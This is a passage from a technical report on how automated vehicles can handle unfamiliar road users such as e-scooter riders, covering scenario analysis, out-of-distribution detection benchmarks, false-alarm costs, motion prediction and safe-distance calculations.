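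Ontologies of this kind also use the **open-world assumption**, which treats a statement the software cannot prove as unknown rather than false. Most databases treat missing statements as false. Westhofen and colleagues give the example of a person the detector misses because a carnival costume gives them an odd shape. Under the open-world assumption, the software does not conclude that the road is empty just because it has no evidence of a road user.

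Under this assumption, the definitions, read strictly, make someone a pedestrian only if the software can prove that the person drives no vehicle. The software therefore does not mislabel a person on an unfamiliar board as a pedestrian, but it also fails to classify them as a vulnerable road user. Engineers have to decide separately what the car should do when the classification is "unknown".

Experience with the ontology is limited. Westhofen and colleagues formalised 16 of roughly 300 phenomena and applied them to 16 drone recordings of junctions in Aachen, which together lasted three minutes. The software found 114,922 instances, or 628 per snapshot, and most were hidden lane markings and similar infrastructure. An analyst looking for a new road user would have to search through all these instances. The researchers question whether the definitions are specific enough.

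### Combining everything with everything

The French transport ministry approaches the problem by combining factors. *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), from the ministry's directorate for infrastructure and transport (DGITM), starts with the manoeuvres of the automated vehicle and the other road user, then varies the surroundings, visibility and speeds.

Engineers can easily generate many scenarios by combining short lists. With 6 manoeuvres, 5 kinds of road user, 8 ways for them to move and 4 states of visibility, they get 960 scenarios. Adding a sixth kind of road user produces another 192, including some that nobody would have imagined. But combining the existing entries can't produce that sixth kind. The method can cover known objects moving in new ways and known types in new cities, but it covers a new object or a new kind of hostility only if somebody adds it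 to the lists.

At a seminar in September 2024, officials and technical experts listed scenarios in seven families, from driving-test manoeuvres to courtesy towards others. Personal mobility devices, the French category that includes e-scooters, appear several times. In one scenario a rider approaches a junction from behind a parked vehicle, and in another a rider ahead swerves onto the sidewalk.

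DGITM acknowledges that generating scenarios cannot verify that designers have considered everything reasonably foreseeable. Its lists have no regulatory force, and a safe response to every entry would not prove a vehicle safe. DGITM wants to use the lists to detect gaps in the designers' analysis. If a listed scenario lies within a vehicle's operational domain and its designers never considered it, an assessor has grounds to suspect that they missed others. The manufacturer remains responsible for scenarios that are not on the lists.

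A car that avoids both slow and fast road users can still hit one moving at a speed in between. DGITM's suggestion that manufacturers identify the most severe scenarios in each family therefore needs care with newcomers. It assumes that a vehicle that copes with these scenarios will cope with milder ones. In the earlier example of a rider 3 metres to the side of the car's path, a car that holds 30 km/h misses a pedestrian at 1.3 metres per second, who arrives after it has passed, and a rider at 7 metres per second, who has already crossed. It hits riders at speeds between roughly 1.8 and 5.4 metres per second, which tests at only the two ends of the range would not reveal.

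The lists also contain scenarios that require caution, such as passing a bus stop or a row of parked cars, where the vehicle should slow down and observe "almost independently of the behaviors of each potential other actor". These scenarios come closest to covering a road user nobody has thought of, because they specify the place but not who might step out.

### Starting from the losses

Other methods start with the harm to avoid and work backwards. The best known is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts first identify the losses, such as a death or a blocked ambulance, and the system states that could lead to them. For each control action, such as braking, they then ask when it would be dangerous to omit it, perform it, start it too early or too late, or stop it too early or too late.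 They turn each answer into a design constraint.

One constraint might be that the car must not enter a space that another road user can reach at the same moment. This rule isn't limited to particular types of road user, such as pedestrians or scooters, so it remains valid when new machines appear. The analysis can also cover new behaviour. Analysts who ask when it is dangerous to keep the brakes on will consider a car stuck in front of a fire station. They can then require a way to move it, even before anyone thinks of stopping cars with traffic cones.

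Such a constraint can be worded without reference to the type of object, but checking it depends on how fast the object moves. In the 1.1 seconds that the car in the example needs to reach the crossing point, a pedestrian covers about 1.4 metres, a scooter at 25 km/h covers 7.6 metres, and one at 45 km/h covers nearly 14. Engineers therefore have to assume a top speed for road users when they choose how far to the side the car must look. The advantage over a scenario catalogue is that this assumption is a single number, so engineers can check whether a new type of road user exceeds it.

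Koopmann and colleagues object to general rules of this type. Their example is "always keep at least 5 metres from other road users", which lowers the measured danger but is not based on any particular cause. The rule does not help a car that skids on an empty icy road, and it makes the car keep needless distance from parked vehicles. Engineers also cannot use it in a safety case to argue that a particular class of danger is under control.

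The first point is a stronger objection to that rule than to starting from losses, because an analysis that lists "the car leaves the road" as a hazard would lead to a separate constraint on skidding. The reduced efficiency is a real drawback, and a rule based on a known cause is probably better for familiar dangers. But engineers have no causal model yet for a road user that nobody has studied, so a general constraint may be all they have.

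### Simulating traffic that does not exist yet

In an agent-based simulation, each simulated road user follows its own rules and reacts to the others. Engineers can therefore ask what would happen if a tenth of the people on a street rode scooters. Weber and colleagues propose coupling such a simulation of city traffic to a model of the automated vehicle. They want to add scenarios from hypothetical future traffic to a database of recorded scenarios.

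They also combine the two sources more directly. The simulator replays a real recording, with the automated car in place of one of the human drivers. The other road users keep to their recorded paths as long as the car behaves much as the driver did. If it deviates significantly, rule-based agents take control of them, because a cyclist who braked for the original driver might not brake for this car.

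Simulation can reveal effects that depend on how many road users of each type there are, which a list of types would miss. If scooters grow from 1 to 10 per cent of road users and everyone mixes at random, encounters between a scooter and another type of road user become about nine times as common, while encounters between two scooters become a hundred times as common. A rider swerving into the traffic lane to avoid another rider may therefore be too rare to matter in the first year but happen every day by the third.

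Simulation results depend on the rules engineers give the agents. In a VVM simulation of a car approaching a crossing, the pedestrian walks at 1 to 10 km/h, follows a fixed path and cannot see the car, so no run includes anyone crossing at scooter speed. Neurohr and colleagues consider it an open problem to prove that a simulation is valid, even for existing traffic. They therefore want real data for checking causal models, but nobody can collect such data for a vehicle that does not exist.

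What-if simulation is most dependable when a known type of road user appears in a new city, because engineers can copy its behaviour from elsewhere and vary only the number of users. For a new object or behaviour, they can simulate several assumed versions, including a rider who never yields and one who stops suddenly. The exact behaviour matters less if the car is safe with all of them. If the car is safe with only one, engineers know to find out first whether real road users behave that way.

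### Generating scenarios with AI

Language models and world models can automate part of this work. A language model can propose scenarios in words and translate them into simulator files. A world model produces sensor images frame by frame in response to what the car does.

A language model draws on text about patents, products and events abroad, so it may suggest a machine or a prank that no test car has recorded. In principle it can cover all four kinds of novelty, but only with suggestions. A world model can show the car's software what a suggested machine might look like, but is weaker on how it moves. Even a convincing video of a rider on an unknown vehicle doesn't measure how quickly that rider can stop.

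A large set of generated scenarios may contain few kinds of road user. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* builds on DeepAccident, a synthetic dataset with 57,000 frames from 690 scenarios, most of them modelled on American crash reports. All the road users in DeepAccident are vehicles, motorcyclists, cyclists or pedestrians.

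A better test of a generator would be to train a language model only on text from before September 2017, ask it for road users that might appear in American cities, and check whether hire scooters are among the answers. Researchers would also have to count the wrong answers. If a model proposes 1,000 machines and three appear within ten years, the list may be complete, but engineers who test every proposal will spend almost all their effort on the 997 that do not appear.

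A list of criticality phenomena can reduce that effort. Engineers can check whether each proposal adds a danger missing from the list. A powered unicycle that moves and brakes like a scooter adds little, so the existing scenarios need only a wider range of speeds. A delivery robot that waits under parked cars would need new tests, even if its arrival seems unlikely.

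## Can a vehicle notice something it was never taught to recognise?

Analysis before release prepares a car only for dangers that somebody has thought of. For any other danger, the car's software has to detect on the road that something unfamiliar is there. Most perception software is closed-set, which means it assigns everything to a class on a fixed list that has no entry for "none of these".

In outline, an object detector finds regions of an image that might contain an object, scores each region against every class on its list, and drops the regions where every score is low. It can therefore miss an unfamiliar road user if no class fits. If one class fits fairly well, the detector wrongly reports that class, often with high confidence.

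Segmentation software labels every pixel of an image, or every point of a scan from a lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses). A closed-set model has to give every object a label it already knows, however strange the object is. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows an armchair that such a model labelled as part of the road. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a chair on the road that a model labelled "other-vehicle" with high certainty. The first error is worse, because the vehicle's planning software will drive over road but will try to avoid a vehicle.

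### E-scooters before and after training

An early detector for e-scooter riders, built by Apurv and colleagues in 2021, made both errors. A standard detector first drew a box around each person. The software then tripled the box's width and extended it downwards by a quarter to include any scooter, and a second network decided whether the person was riding. The system identified 127 of 171 riders, a recall of 74 per cent. The second network mistook 13 of the others for pedestrians. The first stage did not detect the remaining 31 as people, often because they were far away, so better training of the second network could not have helped.

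A year later, Gilroy and colleagues tested how well software could detect riders partly hidden behind other objects. Their 1,130 test images included 543 riders, some of them up to 99 per cent covered. The 2021 method was 44 per cent accurate and their own was 60 per cent accurate, with both rider classifiers trained on the same images. If the box around a person was short for its width, which suggests that something is hiding the legs, their software extended the box down to where the scooter should be.

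Newer results are much better. Rasch and Pai trained three detectors on their Swedish images, which contain 5,091 e-scooter riders, and scored them by average precision. This measure summarises precision (the share of a detector's reports that are correct) over all levels of recall (the share of real objects it finds), and a perfect score is 1. The best detector scored 0.889 for e-scooter riders, 0.813 for cyclists and 0.629 for pedestrians. Pedestrians were often small figures in the background, but riders also scored higher than pedestrians of similar size in the image. The researchers filmed from bicycles and scooters and on foot, mostly by day and in good weather, so the detectors might do worse with images from a car's camera. Still, with enough labelled examples, e-scooter riders were no longer especially hard to detect.

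The same dataset leaves out monowheels, mopeds and large cargo cycles, the last two explicitly because they were rare. A detector trained on it is about as poorly equipped to recognise a monowheel as detectors in 2017 were to recognise a hire scooter.

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, define corner cases relative to the training data. An observation x with label y is a corner case if P(x, y) ≈ 0, where P is the distribution of the training data. It stops being a corner case once the training set includes examples of it. They prefer this definition to lists of difficult scenarios. One such list counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the Level 3 systems of BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams.

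One classification distinguishes semantic corner cases, in which a new object appears in a familiar scene, from covariate ones, in which the whole image looks different, for example because of fog. In a semantic corner case, both the object's label and its local appearance must be nearly absent from the training data. In 2018, the label for e-scooter riders was nearly absent, but their appearance was only partly new, because most of the rider looks like a standing pedestrian. This resemblance makes riders hard to detect for any method that searches for unusual appearance.

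### Scoring how unfamiliar something is

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not come from the distribution that produced the training data. The simplest detection methods take an ordinary closed-set network and calculate an extra number from its outputs. The network produces a raw score zᵢ for each class, known as a logit. The softmax function turns these into probabilities that add up to 1:

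pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Software commonly flags an object as unfamiliar if its highest probability pᵢ is low, its highest raw score zᵢ is low (MaxLogit), its entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ is high, or its energy −log Σ e^(zᵢ) is high. The table shows these four measures for invented scores from a network with three classes, with entropy as a percentage of its maximum.

| | E-scooter rider | Chair | Delivery robot |
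|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores: vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist | 1, 8, 4 | −6, 1, −3 | 1, 0.5, 0.2 |
| Highest probability | 98% (pedestrian) | 98% (pedestrian) | 49% (vehicle) |
| Entropy | 9% | 9% | 95% |
| Highest raw score | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Energy | −8.0 | −1.0 | −1.7 |

Softmax uses only the differences between raw scores. The chair's scores are all 7 lower than the rider's, so there is much less evidence that it is a pedestrian, but its softmax probability is the same. This is one way a closed-set network can be confident about an object unlike anything in its training data. MaxLogit and energy would flag the chair, and all four numbers would flag the robot. None would flag the rider, whose scores are typical of a real pedestrian.

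Nekrasov and colleagues instead trained an ensemble of three networks, which gives a point a high anomaly score where the networks' predictions differ. This fails when all three make the same mistake with high confidence. Another method, RbA, flags points that none of the network's masks for known objects covers.

Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026), in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, look at a network's internal features, the list of numbers it calculates for each lidar point before choosing a class. Their method, LIDO, has four steps:

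1. During training, it averages the features of correctly classified points in each class to form a prototype, giving more weight to confident points.
2. For a new point, it measures the distance to the nearest prototype and multiplies this by the entropy.
3. A second branch of the network learns to give points from known classes long feature vectors, so a short vector f counts as suspicious. Its score is max(0, 1 − ‖f‖²/r), where r is a fixed threshold.
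4. The average of the two scores is the point's anomaly score.

LIDO needs no examples of unknown objects, but it can still miss one whose features happen to lie close to a prototype.

Li and colleagues instead train their network on artificial unknowns. Their software picks a patch of road in a real scan, raises part of it into an irregular bump and labels the bump as unknown. In validation tests, training only on these bumps gave an average precision of 67 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for training only on objects that annotators had left without a class. Those objects are mostly bins, parking meters and lamps, which a network can simply learn to recognise. However, a bump looks more like debris than like a person on a new kind of vehicle, so success with debris may not carry over to riders.

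### Benchmarks with real objects

Two recent benchmarks test these methods on lidar scans of real streets. For STU, Nekrasov and colleagues recorded 70 sequences with unfamiliar objects. For 68 of these, they placed items such as buckets, chairs and surfboards on quiet roads while two spotters watched for traffic. A scan typically has about 100,000 points, and only a few dozen belong to the object.

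*DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, October 2026) presents a second set, with 52 scenes and 12,661 scans in clear and cloudy weather, at night, in rain and in snow. Nineteen scenes contain only known classes. The other 33 add unfamiliar objects, including cardboard boxes, ladders, shopping carts and backpacks. The software has to sort each point into one of 19 known classes or mark it as an outlier.

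The benchmarks use several measures, because a single one can mislead:

- **AUROC** is the chance that a random unknown point gets a higher anomaly score than a random known point. Guessing gives 50 per cent.
- **FPR@95** is the share of known points that the software wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95 per cent of the unknown ones.
- **Average precision** works as it does for scooter riders, but counts points instead of boxes.
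- **Outlier IoU** (intersection over union) is the number of correctly flagged points divided by the number that are flagged, unknown or both.

| Per cent | STU: ensemble, 2025 | STU: Li and colleagues, 2026 | DriveOSS: LIDO, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 86.7 | 99.3 | 91.7 |
| FPR@95 | 58.1 | 3.3 | 32.7 |
| Average precision | 5.2 | 61.3 | 4.4 |
| Outlier IoU | Not reported | Not reported | 1.1 |

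LIDO had the best AUROC, FPR@95 and outlier IoU of all the methods on DriveOSS. Its outlier IoU was only 1.1 per cent, despite an AUROC of 91.7 per cent, because unknown points are so rare, at about 300 per test scan. If a scan has 100,000 points in total, an FPR@95 of 32.7 per cent means that the software flags about 290 unknown points and 32,600 known ones, so fewer than one flagged point in a hundred is unknown.

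These false flags also make systems worse at recognising familiar things. LIDO's mean IoU for the 19 known classes was 41 per cent when it only had to classify them, and fell to 23 per cent when it also had to report outliers. Adding cameras raised one model's accuracy on known classes from 35 to 48 per cent in ordinary scenes, but lowered it from 31 to 28 per cent in the scenes with unfamiliar objects.

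Li and colleagues improved average precision on STU about twelvefold, but a car needs to detect objects, and their method finds no more of them than plain MaxLogit does (25.6 per cent against 26.1 per cent). It does report far fewer false objects. The published ratios imply about 0.4 for every real object in the data, compared with about 23 for MaxLogit. The benchmark counts an object as found only if the flagged points and the true points overlap by at least half. Flagging a third of a chair therefore counts as a miss, so a car might still brake correctly for some of the objects counted as missed.

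Bad weather affects some methods more than others. Schmidt and colleagues added artificial fog to pictures of small obstacles on roads. The lightest fog raised the FPR@95 of one model from 26 to 45 per cent, while another's stayed between 15 and 18 per cent at every density.

Mosco and colleagues consider STU too simple and its unfamiliar objects too few, and they built further tests by inserting computer models of objects into real scans. Yan and colleagues reply that inserted objects cannot fully reproduce real reflections and noise. None of these tests was designed around unfamiliar road users, which is a more serious limitation here. The unknowns in STU and DriveOSS are objects left on or beside the road, so the scores do not show how well software would flag a person riding past on a new kind of machine.

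### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a car's software processes ten scans a second, or 36,000 an hour, and in one of every 1,000 scans it reports an unfamiliar object in the car's path although the road is clear. That makes 36 false alarms an hour.

False alarms tend to persist, because the puddle or shadow that caused one is usually still there a tenth of a second later. If each false scan has an even chance of being followed by another, the 36 scans form 18 episodes. A car can ignore the shorter episodes by reacting only after several alarms in a row, but it keeps moving while it waits.

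| Alarms in a row before braking | Needless braking events per hour | Added delay | Distance covered at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | None | None |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.2 seconds | 1.7 metres |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.4 seconds | 3.3 metres |

In the earlier example of a scooter rider behind a van, the car was 9 metres from the crossing point and needed about 7.5 metres to stop. Waiting for three alarms raises the stopping distance to 9.1 metres, so the car would no longer stop before the crossing point.

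If false scans were independent of one another, three in a row would occur about once in 28,000 hours, and waiting for repeated scans would almost solve the problem of needless braking. An engineer who assumes independence when false scans in fact persist will badly underestimate how often the vehicle brakes needlessly.

If an unfamiliar object that requires braking appears once in 100 hours, a car that waits for three alarms brakes needlessly about 450 times for each justified stop. To brake needlessly only once in 100 hours, it would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 450,000 scans. Engineers can lower the rate by raising the alarm threshold, but the car then misses more real objects. Gilroy and colleagues warn that needless emergency braking can cause rear-end collisions. A milder response, such as slowing gradually, would make each false alarm less harmful.

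The benchmark figures do not translate directly into such a rate, because they cover every point in a scan, including many far from the car's path. Even so, an FPR@95 of 3.3 per cent means that about 3,300 points in a scan of 100,000 are wrongly flagged as unfamiliar, so a car could not brake for every flagged point.

### Detecting obstacles without naming them

A car can also avoid something without classifying it. The oldest approach uses the shape of the lidar scan. Software estimates the ground surface, removes the points on it, groups neighbouring points that remain into clusters, and follows each cluster from scan to scan. It lists the obstacles' positions, sizes and speeds but does not identify them. The armchair that the segmentation model labelled as road would probably appear on this list, because it stands well above the ground.

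Small objects are harder to detect. Nekrasov and colleagues report that ground removal misses many of them and is sensitive to its settings. Clustering can also merge a rider with the parked car beside them, or treat a cloud of steam as a solid object.

An occupancy grid divides the surroundings into cells and estimates the probability that each one is occupied, without needing to separate objects. Suppose the software starts at 50 per cent, and each laser reflection from a cell quadruples the odds that it is occupied. The estimate rises to 80 per cent after one reflection, 94 per cent after two and 98 per cent after three. A dynamic grid also estimates how the contents of each cell are moving.

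Measuring speed from successive scans suits the e-scooter rider, whom the unfamiliarity scores miss. At 25 km/h, the rider moves about 0.7 metres between scans a tenth of a second apart, while a pedestrian moves about 0.14 metres. If each position is accurate to 10 centimetres, the speed calculated from two scans has an error of about 1.4 metres per second, which is usually small enough to distinguish the rider's 6.9 metres per second from the pedestrian's 1.4. The software can therefore calculate that the rider is moving too fast for a pedestrian, even if the detector labels them "pedestrian". It may need more than two scans, because the visible part of a rider changes as they emerge from behind a van.

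*LEGO-Motion* (2025) notes that grids can represent objects of any shape, but that predicting motion in a full three-dimensional grid takes too much computation for real-time driving. Many systems therefore use a flat grid seen from above, in which an overhanging branch can look like an obstacle on the road unless the software also checks its height. A grid also contains no information about how particular kinds of road users behave. *Integrating Specialized and Generic Agent Motion Prediction with Dynamic Occupancy Grid Maps* (2026) combines a grid that does not classify objects with specialized predictions for vehicles, but still lists unclassified objects as a significant challenge.

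Detecting that a space is occupied is easier than detecting that the object in it is unfamiliar. In *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect unfamiliar objects in a three-dimensional grid and reached an AUROC of 65.5 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A car can avoid a solid obstacle without identifying it as unfamiliar, but it needs that information to decide how far to rely on its forecast of what the obstacle will do next.

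### Recognition with words

Vision-language models can name objects that have no labels in driving data. CLIP, a widely used model from OpenAI, has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. Its developers trained both on images and captions from the web, so that an image and its caption produce similar lists. To classify part of a camera image, software compares its list with the lists for a set of words and picks the closest match. Engineers can add "delivery robot" to the set without retraining the model, which is why researchers call such systems open-vocabulary.

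Whoever writes the vocabulary can include any term, but the software can choose only from the terms listed. If these are "vehicle", "pedestrian" and "cyclist", it will pick one of them for an e-scooter rider, just as a closed-set detector would. Adding "unknown object" helps less than one might expect, because the software learned from web captions, which usually name what is in a picture rather than call it unknown.

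A model that generates text does not need a preset list of words to choose from. In *Zero-shot Hazard Identification in Autonomous Driving* (2024), researchers took the five largest pictures of each object in a video and asked a model for the five most likely class names for each picture. They then ranked the roughly 25 words by frequency. Their prompt mentioned unusual hazards "such as various animals on the road", which may help the model identify a kangaroo but mislead it when the object is a new kind of vehicle.

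The method also requires the object to have been located already. *Towards a Multi-Agent Vision-Language System for Zero-Shot Novel Hazardous Object Detection* (2025) uses language models to work out what the hazard is, then uses CLIP to match their answer to boxes from the dataset's annotations. A vehicle on the road has no such annotations. *Vision and Language* (2026) calculates one hazard signal for the whole scene, without boxes. This signal can respond to a danger that no detector has isolated, but it doesn't provide the location a planner needs to steer around it.

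Tests in three dimensions show progress, though performance started low. *OpenAD* (2024) collects unusual objects from 2,000 scenarios in five driving datasets. Open-world models did worse than specialised driving models on data similar to the specialised models' training data, but better on unfamiliar datasets and classes. Some models improved on the familiar data but lost some of their open-world abilities, which testing on familiar data alone would not have revealed.

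*NOVA* (2026) addresses tracking, which means following an object over time without confusing it with others. On nuScenes, it raised the tracking score for classes without training labels from 2.2 to 22.4. The score, AMOTA, subtracts missed objects, false objects and confused identities from a perfect 100, so it can be negative. NOVA scored −142 on these classes with boxes from one open-vocabulary detector and −130 with boxes from another, mainly because the boxes were unreliable.

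### New to whom?

The "novel" classes in some of these tests are ordinary. *Open-Vocabulary BEV Segmentation with 3D-Aware Geometric Constraints* (2026) creates what it calls a "stringent unseen scenario" by removing the labels for trucks, buses and motorcycles. *3D Open-Vocabulary Detection via Visual Alignment and Generative Captions* (2026) includes a test on Waymo's research data that uses none of its labels, but the only categories are vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist. A model trained on web images has seen all of these many times. The tests are a useful measure of whether it can transfer that knowledge to three-dimensional driving data, but they don't measure whether it can recognise something new.

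Whether an object is unknown depends on the model. Nekrasov and colleagues checked their training labels to make sure that none of their test objects appeared there, so a chair on the road was new to their lidar networks, but it would be familiar to CLIP. A fair comparison between the two kinds of model would need objects new to both.

Keeping the test pictures secret does not solve this. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes tests that never leaked but drew on material that was already public, such as a private medical test built from published case reports. A private set of e-scooter photographs would not make e-scooters new to a model trained on thousands of other e-scooter photographs from the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, raise the same doubt about older tests of image distortion, because high scores may mean that models generalise better, or only that the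 distortions were in their training data. They designed six new distortions to avoid this problem. These were a significant challenge for current models, although the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers.

Mislabelled test images can also make software look worse than it is. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reports that 11 popular sets of "unknown" images contain some images of known classes. A detector that correctly recognises one of these loses points for not labelling it unknown.

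Web training helps when a delivery robot that is common in one city arrives in another, because the model was probably trained on pictures from the first city. It helps less with a machine that nobody has photographed yet, which the model can only describe by its resemblance to things in its training data. Kick scooters were common long before hire e-scooters, so a model trained on images from before 2017 might well have described the first people to hire e-scooters as people on scooters. That would have been better than "pedestrian", but it would have left out the motor and therefore the likely speed.

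As with a scenario generator, a detection model could be tested by training it only on data from before a cut-off date, then showing it pictures of road users that appeared later. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) suggests dividing the categories in three-dimensional datasets into known and unknown, but this is not enough for a web-trained model, because pictures of the "unknown" categories are already online. The training data would also have to exclude early pictures of prototypes. Until someone runs such a test, high scores on chairs, trucks and shopping carts are weak evidence that a model will notice a vehicle that first goes on sale next year.

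## How should a vehicle drive near something it cannot classify?

How fast a car should drive past an unfamiliar object it has detected depends on where the object could be in the next few seconds. Software can forecast the object's most likely movement, but this usually requires the object's class. It can also calculate every movement the object could physically make. This works without a class, but engineers have to supply limits on the object's speed and acceleration, and they have to guess those limits for a new kind of machine.

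### Learned forecasts

A learned predictor takes the recent track of each road user, often with a map, and outputs one or more future paths with probabilities. Developers train it on recordings that show what each road user did next. The survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two common ways to handle different kinds of road user. One network can take the class as an extra input, or the software can classify the road user first and then use a module built for that class. With the second method, software that has no module for delivery robots has to use one built for something else.

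In *Trajectory Prediction for Heterogeneous Agents*, De Almeida, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested five kinds of predictor with and without class labels, and the labels improved accuracy in most settings. If correct labels help, wrong ones probably do harm. A new kind of road user is an extreme case of a rare class, and when some classes were much rarer than others, some deep networks in the study did worse than a simple map of typical speeds and directions.

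The network in effect predicts that a new kind of road user will behave like whatever it most resembles in the training data. Even after the car has measured an e-scooter rider's speed, it still uses data on pedestrians to forecast how the rider will brake or turn.

A predictor can also use the probabilities of all classes instead of only the most likely one. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) tested the same planner in simulation with two nearly identical predictors, only one of which was designed to use these probabilities. When planning eight seconds ahead, the planner scored 0.79 with that predictor and 0.55 with the other. But the simulator supplied no class probabilities, so the test doesn't show how much they help when the car meets an object whose class is uncertain. Class probabilities also cover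 only known classes, so a rider classified as 98 per cent likely to be a pedestrian will still get a pedestrian's forecast.

A much simpler rule, that every object keeps its current velocity, scored 0.72 in the same test. Its average position error over eight seconds was 3.9 metres, compared with 4.7 and 5.7 for the learned predictors. The rule works without classifying the object, so it is a reasonable fallback for unfamiliar ones, but it fails when an object starts, stops or turns.

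Software can also predict movement without classifying objects, much as an occupancy grid detects obstacles without classifying them. *Weakly and Self-Supervised Class-Agnostic Motion Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes several such methods, but according to *LEGO-Motion*, they ignore interactions between road users and allow physically inconsistent motion. In *Integrating Specialized and Generic Agent Motion Prediction with Dynamic Occupancy Grid Maps*, one kind of forecast tended to omit pedestrians because they were small and slow, but a second forecast kept them.

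Developers cannot add the new class to a learned predictor simply by training the existing network on it, because the network then loses accuracy on the old classes. Schischka, Gosala and colleagues (2026), who give e-scooters as an example of a new class, tested this in *Class-Incremental Motion Forecasting*. The accuracy score for cars fell to zero, compared with 46 per cent for a network trained on all classes together.

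Standard rankings may not reveal that a trajectory predictor handles new kinds of road user poorly. Yao, Yan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations* that developers rank predictors on data similar to the training data, and they recommend adding tests on unfamiliar data.

### Bounding every possible movement

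Althoff and Magdici, in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*, object that a probability of collision cannot prove that a manoeuvre is free of collisions. Set-based prediction aims for such a proof by calculating everywhere a road user could be:

1. The software starts from the measured position and speed, with a margin for measurement error.
2. It applies every acceleration up to an assumed limit, which gives the region the road user could occupy at each future moment.
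3. It removes the parts that the road user could reach only by breaking a traffic rule.
4. It plans a path for the car that stays outside what remains.

If an object can accelerate at up to a in any direction, then after t seconds it is within ½at² of the point it would have reached at constant velocity. With a limit of 2 m/s², this radius is 1 metre after one second and 9 metres after three. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) uses 9 m/s² as the physical limit for a car, which gives a radius of about 40 metres after three seconds and would cover the whole width of most streets. Assuming a generous limit is therefore safe but may leave the automated vehicle without a path it can take.

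The traffic rules in the third step keep the region small enough to be useful. CommonRoad's *SPOT*, a software tool for set-based prediction, assumes that each road user obeys the rules until that road user breaks one. It then drops the assumption for that road user, which enlarges the region and leaves the car less space. This approach suits a scooter rider already seen riding against the traffic, but it does not protect against the first violation. It may also be unclear which rules apply to a new kind of machine.

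Different road users need different models of motion. Koschi, Pek and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich and BMW, developed a set-based method for pedestrians because no existing one worked both on and off marked roads. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) explains that engineers normally use a known model to calculate the region a pedestrian could reach, and that estimating this region from recorded tracks can make it far too large. For a machine new to the roads, engineers may have neither a model nor recordings.

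The method can also cover road users who may be hidden from the car, as in Koschi and Althoff's *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (2020). *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) gives a hidden road user a range of possible starting positions and speeds. According to the paper, its planner avoided every collision at three simulated junctions and still got through traffic fast enough. This works as long as the hidden road user's real speed lies within the range.

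### Safe-distance rules

Formal safe-distance rules put similar assumptions into a formula. The best known are part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017. For a car following another road user, the minimum gap is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here vᵣ is the speed of the car behind and v_f is the speed of the road user in front. The car behind accelerates at no more than a during its reaction time of ρ seconds, then brakes at b or harder. The road user in front can brake no harder than B.

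Suppose a car follows an e-scooter, both at 25 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s² and b = 6 m/s². If the scooter brakes at no more than 4 m/s², a gap of 3 metres is enough. If it can brake at 8 m/s², the gap must be 6 metres, and if the rider falls and stops almost instantly, 9 metres. The formula is correct in each case, but engineers have to know B, the scooter's maximum deceleration. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, lists the kinds of assumption such safety models should include but leaves the numbers to whoever applies it.

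### How the assumed class sets the speed

Suppose an object is 10 metres from the point where its path crosses the car's. At 2 m/s, a brisk walk, it arrives in 5 seconds. At 7 m/s, the speed of an e-scooter, it arrives in about 1.4 seconds. The car is travelling at 40 km/h, reacts after 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². It takes about 2.4 seconds to stop and covers about 16 metres, 5.6 before the brakes act and 10.3 while braking. The car will therefore stop more than 2 seconds before a walker arrives, but it will still be moving when a scooter does.

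To stop within 1.4 seconds, the car can go no faster than 6 × (1.43 − 0.5) = 5.6 m/s, or about 20 km/h. The table repeats the calculation for other speeds.

| Object's assumed speed | Time until it arrives | Highest speed at which the car can stop in time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s (brisk walk) | 5.0 s | 97 km/h |
| 4 m/s (run) | 2.5 s | 43 km/h |
| 7 m/s (e-scooter at 25 km/h) | 1.4 s | 20 km/h |
| 12.5 m/s (e-scooter at 45 km/h) | 0.8 s | 6 km/h |

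If the planner assumes the object is a pedestrian, the vehicle can continue at 40 km/h, but if it assumes a scooter, the vehicle has to halve its speed.

Requiring the car to be at a standstill is stricter than necessary if the object is certain to keep to its path. The car then only has to stop short of the crossing point, and if that point is 12 metres ahead, 34 km/h is slow enough. The stricter rule also protects a rider who swerves towards the car, which is a sensible precaution with something unfamiliar. At 40 km/h the car meets neither requirement. Even with full braking, it reaches the crossing point after 1.2 seconds, still travelling at about 24 km/h, and the scooter runs into it 0.2 seconds later, when a walker would still be 7 metres away.

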